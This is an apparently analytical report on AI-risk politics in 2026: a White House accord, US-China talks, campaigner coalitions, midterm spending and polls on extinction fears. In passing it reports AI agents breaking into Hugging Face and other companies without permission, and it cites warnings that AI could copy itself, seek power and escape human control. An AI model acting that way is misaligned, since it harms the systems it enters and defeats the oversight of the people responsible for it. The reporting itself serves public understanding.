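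In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The name follows his order that the government say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and doesn't indicate how capable he thinks AI is. One of the Force's vice-chairs is Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several leading AI companies for possible deception and risks to consumers. Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety as an excuse to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. He would rather apply existing law, and the Force is considering how far that law already makes AI companies liable for harm.

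Officials met the six companies again on 3 December and set some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor and form its internal team by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them, though they could dismiss the auditors without breaking any law.

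The White House's statement says the controls should monitor "the alignment of models", so that the models do not get into other systems unexpectedly. Twelve years earlier, hardly anyone outside Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's circles used "alignment" in that sense. The accord doesn't mention extinction, but it treats a model escaping its owner's control as a problem in its own right, alongside misuse by people. That is a considerable change for an administration this hostile to the movement, even if the hacking of 2026 did more than any argument to bring it about.

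### China and the talks with Washington

Effective altruism has little presence in China, so Chinese policy helps show whether governments would worry about AI without it. Most of China's binding rules were written for reasons other than concern about AI safety and ethics. Its 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, reflect the government's fear of what people might read. They require companies to assess the security of public chatbots, register them, and keep their output in line with "core socialist values".

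In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework warning that AI might in future acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. This is very close to Bostrom's account of why a machine with almost any goal would be dangerous. The committee could have reached the general worry by itself, but it probably got the full list from elsewhere.

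Concern about extreme risks most likely reached the framework through scientists. The Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, has written about these risks with Bengio and Hinton. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes international work on AI safety, is a weak link to effective altruism, as its founder was once an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI. But the framework is only guidance, and it puts loss of control near the end of a long list that starts with more ordinary faults.

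China and the United States have also begun to discuss the dangers of AI with each other. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little more happened until May 2026, when Xi and Trump agreed to start a dialogue on AI. The two sides seemed to want to discuss different things. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", while a Tsinghua scholar suggested comparing notes on youth unemployment.

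After a second summit in September, the White House said the U.S.-China dialogue on AI would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also planned a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. In November, Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*).

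Experts interviewed for Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* described possible incidents much like those of the summer. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Both are cases of losing control of AI, the danger AI safety researchers started from, but on a small enough scale that two rival states can discuss them without agreeing on whether AI threatens humanity.

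The Chinese government shares part of the concern. Its specialists have written about the danger of machines taking control, and its diplomats will discuss accidents, but there is no sign that either group has made extinction a priority. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow, because China still believes it can catch up. Triolo says that for the warning channel to have information to pass on, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. In the United States, that requirement has so far come mainly from the states.

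## Which campaigners and politicians now press the issue, and do they mean the same thing?

By autumn 2026, bishops, screenwriters, bereaved parents and people who lived near data centres were campaigning about AI. Most had no connection with effective altruism. They often blamed the same companies, but few made human extinction their main concern.

### What would satisfy each group?

The neighbours of a planned data centre worry about water, noise and electricity bills, so many would be content if the company built it somewhere else. A screenwriter might settle for a good contract. PauseAI, a protest group that wants companies to stop training more powerful models, would keep protesting even if the neighbours and the screenwriter got what they wanted.

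| Campaigners | Main fear | Main demand | EA money or founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic and evangelical leaders | Lost dignity and work, machines that kill | Limits on AI in war; for some, no superintelligence | None known |
| Unions and artists | Lost jobs, copied work | Consent, pay and a say over how employers use AI | None known |
| Parents' groups | Chatbots that harm children | Age limits and liability | Few, though some safety groups now work with them |
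| Data-centre opponents | Bills, water, noise | Local bans | None known |
| Civil-rights and AI ethics groups | Discrimination, surveillance, corporate power | Audits and enforceable rights | None known |
| PauseAI, Stop the AI Race | Extinction | A pause | Close personal ties |
| Future of Life Institute | Loss of control | A ban on superintelligence | Yes |

The Catholic Church came to AI through its teaching on work and war. Pope Leo XIV took his name partly from Leo XIII, who defended workers during the industrial revolution. In his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, he warned of "new digital slaveries" and wanted AI "disarmed", according to Semafor's *Pope calls for 'disarming' of AI in first encyclical* (2026). He also argued that higher profits cannot justify systematically sacrificing jobs. An Anthropic co-founder helped him present the document in Rome, so the Vatican and the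 AI safety community are in contact, but the Pope's concerns about jobs and weapons don't depend on Bostrom's work. A Vatican note from January 2025 used the phrase "existential risk" to describe the danger from autonomous weapons.

Unions have sacrificed more for their concern than most people who sign statements. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract under which studios cannot make them use it. They easily meet the test of making sacrifices for their concern, but not the test of sharing the same concern, because the contract would do nothing if a developer lost control of a model.

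The protest groups are much closer to effective altruism. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, had worked for Rethink Priorities, an effective altruist research organisation. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco in March 2026.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute assembled the broadest coalition so far with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Almost 65,000 people had signed within weeks, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

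Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed, as expected. So did Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pope's adviser on AI, two prominent American evangelicals, Prince Harry and Kate Bush. Earlier that year, the singer had joined more than 1,000 musicians on a silent album protesting British plans to let AI companies train on copyrighted music.

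A signature on this statement is better evidence of a shared concern than one on the institute's 2015 letter, which only called for research. This statement's signatories asked for a ban on the technology that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had warned about. But the two conditions let people sign for different reasons. Someone who trusts neither the companies nor the scientists could sign because they want the public to have a veto.

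The signatories gave different reasons, several of which Hardin (2026) quotes in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The actor Stephen Fry feared a power that people "could neither understand nor control", which is almost exactly the AI safety concern. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt asked whether AI needed to "groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and sell advertising, and said that this was what the big companies really meant by superintelligence. Both men signed the same statement, but a company could stop doing everything Gordon-Levitt complained about and still build what Fry feared.

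Even the press was unsure what the signatories wanted to ban. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) described the target as a system that could do many tasks better than humans. The institute had set a much higher bar, defining superintelligence as AI that could outperform all humans at most mental tasks.

### Sanders, Bannon and Hawley

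Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, came to the issue through his concern about jobs and the power of billionaires. In December 2025 he called for a moratorium on building data centres, so that democracy could catch up with the technology. Two months later he went to MIRI's offices in Berkeley to meet Yudkowsky and Soares, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He didn't get his politics from them, since he had been attacking concentrated wealth for decades, but some of his interest in the risk of human extinction may have come from that meeting.

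Bannon shares Sanders's dislike of technology billionaires but little else. In 2025 he campaigned against a plan in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, also opposed the plan. In a speech that September, Hawley attacked Silicon Valley's transhumanism as a threat to ordinary workers. The founders of the Singularity Institute had shared that transhumanism, and the people warning about superintelligence had often belonged to the same circles as the people building it.

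Hawley's bills show that one politician can hold several of these concerns at once. In September 2025, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. A month later, the two senators proposed banning AI companions for children, after parents who blamed chatbots for their teenagers' suicides testified to Hawley's subcommittee. In November, he and another Democrat, Mark Warner, proposed that companies report the jobs they cut because of AI. The first bill could have come from an AI safety group, but the other two have different origins, and Hawley would probably have introduced them even if nobody had worried about AI causing human extinction.

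### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many AI ethicists think the attention to extinction risk has done damage. In June 2023, a month after the one-sentence extinction statement, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, which responds to them, also quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

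They argue that concern about extinction competes with concern about present harms for newspaper space, lawmakers' time and funders' money, all of which are limited. In their view, discrimination and faked pornography have known victims, while extinction is speculation about machines that don't exist. A minister who spends the afternoon on runaway superintelligence has less time for people whom a benefits system has wrongly cut off. They also argue that talk of godlike machines benefits companies by drawing attention away from what those companies are doing now.

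Critics in poorer countries also object to how the burdens of the digital economy are shared. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy countries' focus on extinction draws investment into that economy, while its burdens fall on the global South. It questions why extinction should be the most important risk, without dismissing it altogether, and points to the harm misinformation was doing in Kenya before chatbots arrived. It also cites a House of Lords committee that called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned policymakers not to let them distract from immediate risks, which it listed as cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. An AI ethicist concerned about biased hiring might reasonably consider those priorities a distraction too.

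*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps and gives reasons to doubt each one. One step is that warnings of extinction increase hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and fast progress then made people worry about extinction. Even if the warnings did bring in money, more investment in AI would not necessarily mean less attention to its harms. These are good replies to the claim that fear of extinction fuelled the boom, but they don't answer the point about the minister's afternoon, which would hold even if the warnings had brought in no money.

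### What Hoes and Gilardi tested

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of the argument on members of the public. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first and third included only Americans, and half the participants in the second were British. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat. A second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the texts in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed only in content.

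Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. Those who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but no less capable of causing immediate harm. In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

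One result did fit the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so some would look significant by chance, and after they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Its figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so they are hard to reconcile with a fall as large as 0.42. But participants in the second experiment each rated one randomly chosen immediate harm, while those in the third rated all of them, which may explain some of the difference.

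The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or lost jobs. But rating scales are a poor way to detect competition for attention, because people can give two dangers the same high rating. The first two experiments also asked participants to rank risks, which forces a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi dropped the rankings from the third and did not use them to judge the distraction argument. The experiments measured opinions just after people had read five short texts, whereas critics complain about years of coverage.

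The experiments could not test what happens to budgets, expert appointments and lawmakers' time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes the same point and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas obscure documented harms. Governments' choices provide mixed evidence, since Britain's institute dropped its work on bias but the EU legislated on both kinds of risk. The distraction argument is probably right about some small institutions with fixed budgets and wrong about the public.

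Extinction has not held the public's attention very well, which gives campaigners another reason to doubt that it crowds out other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages centred on extinction have not produced sustained action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have nothing in their own lives to compare with the end of humanity. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern. Two of these researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which promotes public engagement with AI risk, so they have an interest in finding better messages.

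### Does the safety movement need ordinary people?

Transformer argues that the AI safety field has kept the public out and has suffered as a result. For years the field's leading figures preferred long blog posts and private meetings with officials to mass politics. Some feared, with some reason, that publicity would start a race to build the AI they were worried about. Bostrom's book helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

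The protests have been small. PauseAI's biggest, in London in February, drew about 300 people. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred came to the March protest in San Francisco, most of them men and nearly all white. One of their demands was that chief executives promise to pause if everyone else did.

Insiders have made similar complaints. When 17 prominent AI safety experts were surveyed about the community's mistakes, their main answers were that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

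Alex McCoy, who organises the left for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks people turn up for concerns they already have, such as their jobs, their children and surveillance. He thinks these concerns stem from the same problem that AI safety researchers fear, which is that a few unaccountable people are building whatever they like. He argues that Congress will eventually pass something, and that whoever has organised by then will shape it.

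Anton Leicht, a prominent commentator on AI policy, worries that a movement that campaigns on everything would drop the one danger the safety community exists to prevent. He also thinks the community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could lose both. The Center for AI Safety ran into a problem of this kind after it hired the video producer John Sherman to reach the public. They parted ways about two weeks later, after clips emerged in which he called burning down the laboratories a "proper reaction" to the AI race. Sherman said he regretted the words.

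In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about extinction risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Many strangers on Instagram and Reddit cheered it, apparently because the target was a rich technology executive. Transformer takes their reaction as a sign of how much anger a better-organised movement could turn into politics. The reaction also illustrates what Leicht fears, since a movement that recruited those people would have to speak for them.

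Recent policy gives some support to both McCoy and Leicht. Illinois passed a law on catastrophic risk, although its sponsor had argued for it by citing more familiar harms, whereas the White House's framework put children first and left out catastrophic risk. This may be because an AI safety group helped shape the Illinois bill. A coalition can probably be as broad as it likes in public as long as someone drafting the bill still cares about losing control of AI.

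The Future of Life Institute, which has effective altruist roots, has already broadened its work to include the parents' cause. Hardin notes that in March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from companion chatbots. There is less sign that the parents have taken up the risk of human extinction.

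### The midterms of 2026

Two rival networks of political committees together spent more than $117 million on the American midterm elections. One of them, Public First, wants stricter regulation. Its advocacy arm had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Dario Amodei is also a donor.

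Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) lists the group's main donors as OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each in 2025. The technology investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway also gave money.

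| Network | Spent | Candidates backed | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | over $63 million | 17 | 10 |
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 48 | 41 |

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported these results when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Leading the Future's success rate was 85% and Public First's was 59%, but many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats and had little record on AI. Both networks also avoided most of the close races in November. HR NEWS cites an analysis by *The Intercept* showing that they spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

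The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who had written New York's law on frontier models and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and in June he lost the Democratic primary. The industry's money can hardly be the whole explanation, because Public First spent nearly twice as much. The campaign against Bores also lost Leading the Future some donor support. Brockman dropped a plan to give it another $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested, and Conway later said he would not donate again.

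The industry did badly in some of its other big races. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but then backed state regulation that the group's donors oppose.

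Data centres mattered more to many voters than either network did. Forty-three cities voted to restrict them. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*, report that Democrats in Texas and Ohio campaigned on unease about data centres and beat Republican incumbents. But Democrats generally did very well that year, so these victories don't show how many votes the issue won. HR NEWS also notes that voters did not yet rank AI among the issues that decided their vote.

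Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, a Democrat who won easily, said in his election-night victory speech that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their own AI could end humanity. He raised extinction as part of a populist case against the very rich, and someone who had read Bostrom might agree with all of it but want more about the AI itself.

A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, spent over $1 million against a Democratic congressman in California and a Republican candidate in Montana, both of whom lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The group has said it will oppose candidates the AI industry supports.

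Leading the Future needs less from Congress than its opponents do, because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Even the House members who won with Public First's help have different priorities. Scott Wiener wrote California's law on catastrophic risk, and Manny Rutinel sponsored Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Valerie Foushee, who beat a progressive challenger in her primary, promised to regulate chatbots. Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, wants the government to test AI for nuclear dangers.

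## What does the public think, and did it learn this from effective altruists?

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, and in one September 2026 poll nearly three-quarters were concerned that it could threaten human survival. Hardly any Americans could explain what effective altruism is, but they could still have picked up the concern from effective altruists indirectly, through open letters, company executives and the evening news. The share who appear worried is considerably smaller when pollsters ask how high the risk is or how much it matters compared with other problems.

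### The American polls of autumn 2026

Several pollsters surveyed Americans about AI in September and October 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and the warnings from people inside the companies. Reuters and Ipsos questioned 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Of those surveyed, 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13% thought it would be a bad thing, and the rest weren't sure or didn't answer. When they had to choose between developing AI safely and keeping the United States in the lead, 73% chose safety and 23% chose the lead.

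From 16 to 18 September, CBS News and YouGov polled 2,051 adults (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using AI to do harm. They wanted development to slow down, but very few wanted it to stop.

In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers.

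The eight-in-ten figure is weak evidence of a mandate for AI safety, because few people would tell a pollster that they wanted AI out of human control. Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) reported a similar result from well before ChatGPT. In a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, 82% agreed that robots and AI need careful management.

Support for halting AI development depends heavily on what other options people are given. In April 2023, YouGov asked people about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, randomly assigning them one of three wordings. The pause was supported by 57% of those asked the plain question, 61% of those also shown the fears quoted from the Future of Life Institute's open letter, and 60% of those shown both the fears and the critics' reply. YouGov concluded that the arguments made little difference. The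 Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that just under two-thirds of the 2,000 adults in its survey supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. The institute campaigns for such limits, but its figure is in line with YouGov's.

Support for a pause looks much lower when people can also choose a slowdown. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave Americans four options. 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Apparently, many people who support a pause when the alternative is to oppose one would accept a slowdown instead.

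### How many people fear extinction?

Quinnipiac also found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos about two weeks later, only 33% said there was a high risk of human extinction from AI. That poll questioned 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

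The 40-point difference comes from the wording of the questions, since opinion can't have fallen that far in two weeks. The first question was about concern and the second was about the size of the risk. It is reasonable to be concerned about something unlikely if it would be bad enough.

Other pollsters have worded the question differently. A *Politico* poll in September asked more than 2,000 adults how great the chance was that advanced AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). In October 2025, Yahoo and YouGov asked 1,770 adults how likely it was that AI would do so (Android Central, 2025, *AI can do a lot of things*). Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, the magazine *The Argument* asked 3,008 registered voters about extinction, and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses their answers. YouGov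 (2025) asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, rather than about a threat to its survival.

| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |
| *Politico*, September 2026 | At least a "moderate" chance that AI could destroy humanity | about 67% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% |
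| YouGov, June 2025 | Concerned about AI causing the end of the human race | 43% |
| ABC/*Washington Post*/Ipsos, October 2026 | A "high risk" of human extinction | 33% |
| *The Argument*, May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% of voters |

The three autumn polls are more alike than this range suggests. Quinnipiac's 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned, and the 38% is not far from the 33% who saw a high risk in October. Another 25% told Quinnipiac that they were not so concerned or not concerned at all, and 22% told *Politico* that the risk was very small or zero. Roughly a third of Americans seem to take the danger very seriously, roughly a quarter dismiss it, and the rest think it could happen.

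People's opinions may be even less settled than that suggests. In the Yahoo poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that people couldn't control it, so at least 24% called both likely. Some may have meant only that each had a fair chance, but others were probably agreeing with whatever statement they read.

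In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 people about nine possible causes of human extinction. AI came fifth, with 46% at least somewhat concerned, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). But 25% were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, so a fair amount of the concern in such polls reflects very little thought.

When the same poll first asked about the end of humanity from any cause, 43% were concerned, fewer than were later concerned about AI alone. AI researchers' answers to AI Impacts were inconsistent in the same way. YouGov suggests that naming a cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned about it. If so, every poll that asks specifically about AI probably overstates how worried people were before they were polled.

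### The long rise and the summer of 2026

Asking the same question repeatedly gives better evidence of change than comparing answers to two different questions. The Pew Research Center has the longest regular series on AI in general. It has asked every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the latest results, from 3,488 adults in June 2026.

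YouGov has asked several times whether people are concerned that AI will end the human race. In November 2023, 43% were in the two most concerned groups (YouGov, 2023). In late 2024, the share was 36%, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports the latest figures by ideology.

| Year | Pew: more concerned than excited | YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race |
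|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | |
| 2022 | 38% | |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% (April), 43% (November) |
| 2024 | 51% | 36% (November–December) |
| 2025 | 50% | 37% (March), 43% (June) |
| 2026 | 52% | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

Nearly all of the rise in Pew's series came between December 2022, a couple of weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the following summer. The total has hardly changed since, but concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The share of young people who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years also rose, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

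Concern about extinction, by contrast, fell by about ten points after the spring of 2023 and had recovered most of that by June 2025, a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It did not grow steadily as AI became more capable.

Zhang and Dafoe's survey suggests what the public thought before ChatGPT, although their question was different. They asked whether machines able to do nearly all paid work as well as people would be good or bad for humanity. About a third expected the effect to be bad, including 12% who expected it to be extremely bad, possibly to the point of human extinction. About a quarter expected it to be good.

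General opinion of AI worsened again in 2025, though not in every poll. The share of people who told YouGov that AI would have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. But Gallup and Bentley University found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. Gallup also let people answer that AI did equal amounts of both, and more than half did, so many may have switched to that answer.

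By the following spring, well before the summer's incidents, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that more people saw harm in AI's effect on their daily lives. Jobs were again part of this. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

There is little sign that more Americans came to think AI was advancing too quickly after the July break-in, when the danger that researchers had been describing for years seemed to appear in the news. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for February 2026, and the Associated Press found 64% in October. Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. YouGov (2026) had already found 71% in early May,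 so most Americans held this view before the break-in.

In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of respondents who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the series began in March. Each poll had a margin of error of three points, so the rise could be chance. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

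YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) takes a less cautious view of the September polling. It may be right about the fear of extinction. No other pollster seems to have asked about extinction in the same words shortly before and after the summer, and the 61% figure for liberals is far above any earlier figure for the whole population. But the incidents seem to have confirmed what many people already thought about the speed of AI and its effect on society.

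### Jobs, fraud and loneliness come first

In *The Argument*'s poll, 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. Voters who thought extinction likely but did not name AI made up 25% of the total, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did name AI.

The gap is partly a result of the question. Voters who can name only two issues will mostly choose things like prices and health care, just as researchers who could name only one worry about AI rarely chose extinction. Even so, someone who expected humanity to die out would surely name it as one of the two. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion, where opinion moved sharply only after the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*. He was speaking before the summer's break-ins,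 which affected companies but didn't change most people's daily lives.

People rank AI highly when asked about their fears rather than about voting. Chapman University asks Americans each year how much they fear each item on a long list. In its spring 2026 survey, AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy came seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). No fear about AI had reached the top ten before. AI replacing people at work and AI damaging personal relationships were both in the top 25. Corrupt government officials came first, as they do every year.

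These are mostly the subjects of AI ethics, or ordinary worries about money and politics. Polls that ask about several dangers at once put extinction below them. In the October poll by ABC, the *Post* and Ipsos, the shares who saw a high risk were:

- 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems
- 65% for the loss of many jobs
- 62% for people losing the ability to make decisions without AI
- 54% for greater economic inequality
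- 33% for human extinction

In its June 2025 survey, YouGov asked about concern instead and found a similar order. Of the adults surveyed, 63% were very concerned about fake video and audio, 50% about dependence on technology, and 46% about people spending less time together in person, but only 16% about extinction. In a separate survey about technology in general, YouGov found that 41% worried that some technology would end the human race, while more than 80% worried about misinformation and about privacy.

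The hacking figure is the closest of these to AI safety, and it came out after a summer in which AI agents hacked several companies. But respondents who fear hacking may be thinking of criminals who use AI. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting autonomously.

One person can hold several of these fears, some stronger than others. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving lorries that run all day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which robots try to wipe people out, and said he didn't know where AI would end up. A poll could accurately count him as worried about jobs or about killer machines, depending on what it asked.

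### Britain, Europe and Asia

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI. Pew surveyed 25 countries for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) and found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, as were half of Italians. The share was about four in ten in Britain, about three in ten in Germany and only 16% in South Korea.

Britons have since become more worried about AI, although the evidence is less detailed than for the United States. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after a week of warnings about the technology, so some of the worry it measured may be a short-lived reaction to the news.

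People in much of Asia are more positive about AI. When Ipsos asked people in 32 countries in 2024 whether products that use AI had more benefits than drawbacks, 83% agreed in China and 80% in Indonesia, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Online surveys in countries such as China and Indonesia reach mainly educated city-dwellers, who probably like new technology more than other people there do. These questions are also about products and daily life, so someone who likes chatbots may still worry about what more capable AI will do.

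How worried people are about AI in each country doesn't match how strong effective altruism is there. The movement began largely in Oxford and has far more followers in Britain and Germany than in Italy, yet Italians are more worried than Britons or Germans. Attitudes to jobs, government and foreign technology companies are more likely explanations for the differences.

### Have people heard of effective altruism?

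In 2022 Rethink Priorities, an effective altruist research organisation, surveyed about 6,000 American adults and asked those who said they had heard of effective altruism to explain it. About 7% knew what it was by a lenient standard, and fewer than 3% by a strict one.

Even if all of the 7% had feared extinction, they would have been less than a sixth of the 46% who told YouGov in April 2023 that they were concerned about it. More people have probably heard of effective altruism since then, because of Bankman-Fried's trial and the Trump administration's attacks on the movement, but these are unlikely to have converted many of them.

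The fear was also common before the movement spent much on AI. In a 2015 Monmouth University poll, a year before Open Philanthropy made the subject a focus area, 44% of Americans said they were worried that intelligent machines could threaten the existence of the human race. Bostrom's book was out by then, and the physicist Stephen Hawking had recently given a widely reported warning. But most of those who were worried are more likely to have seen *2001: A Space Odyssey* or *The Terminator* than to have read Bostrom.

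Films can explain why the fear was so widespread but not why it changed, because *The Terminator* has been around since 1984. They gave people a picture of the danger before capable machines arrived. That picture differs somewhat from effective altruists' own. Theusch remembered robots that "came back and killed everybody", which is closer to the robot revolt in *R.U.R.* than to anything in Bostrom's work.

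### The letters, the news and the pollsters

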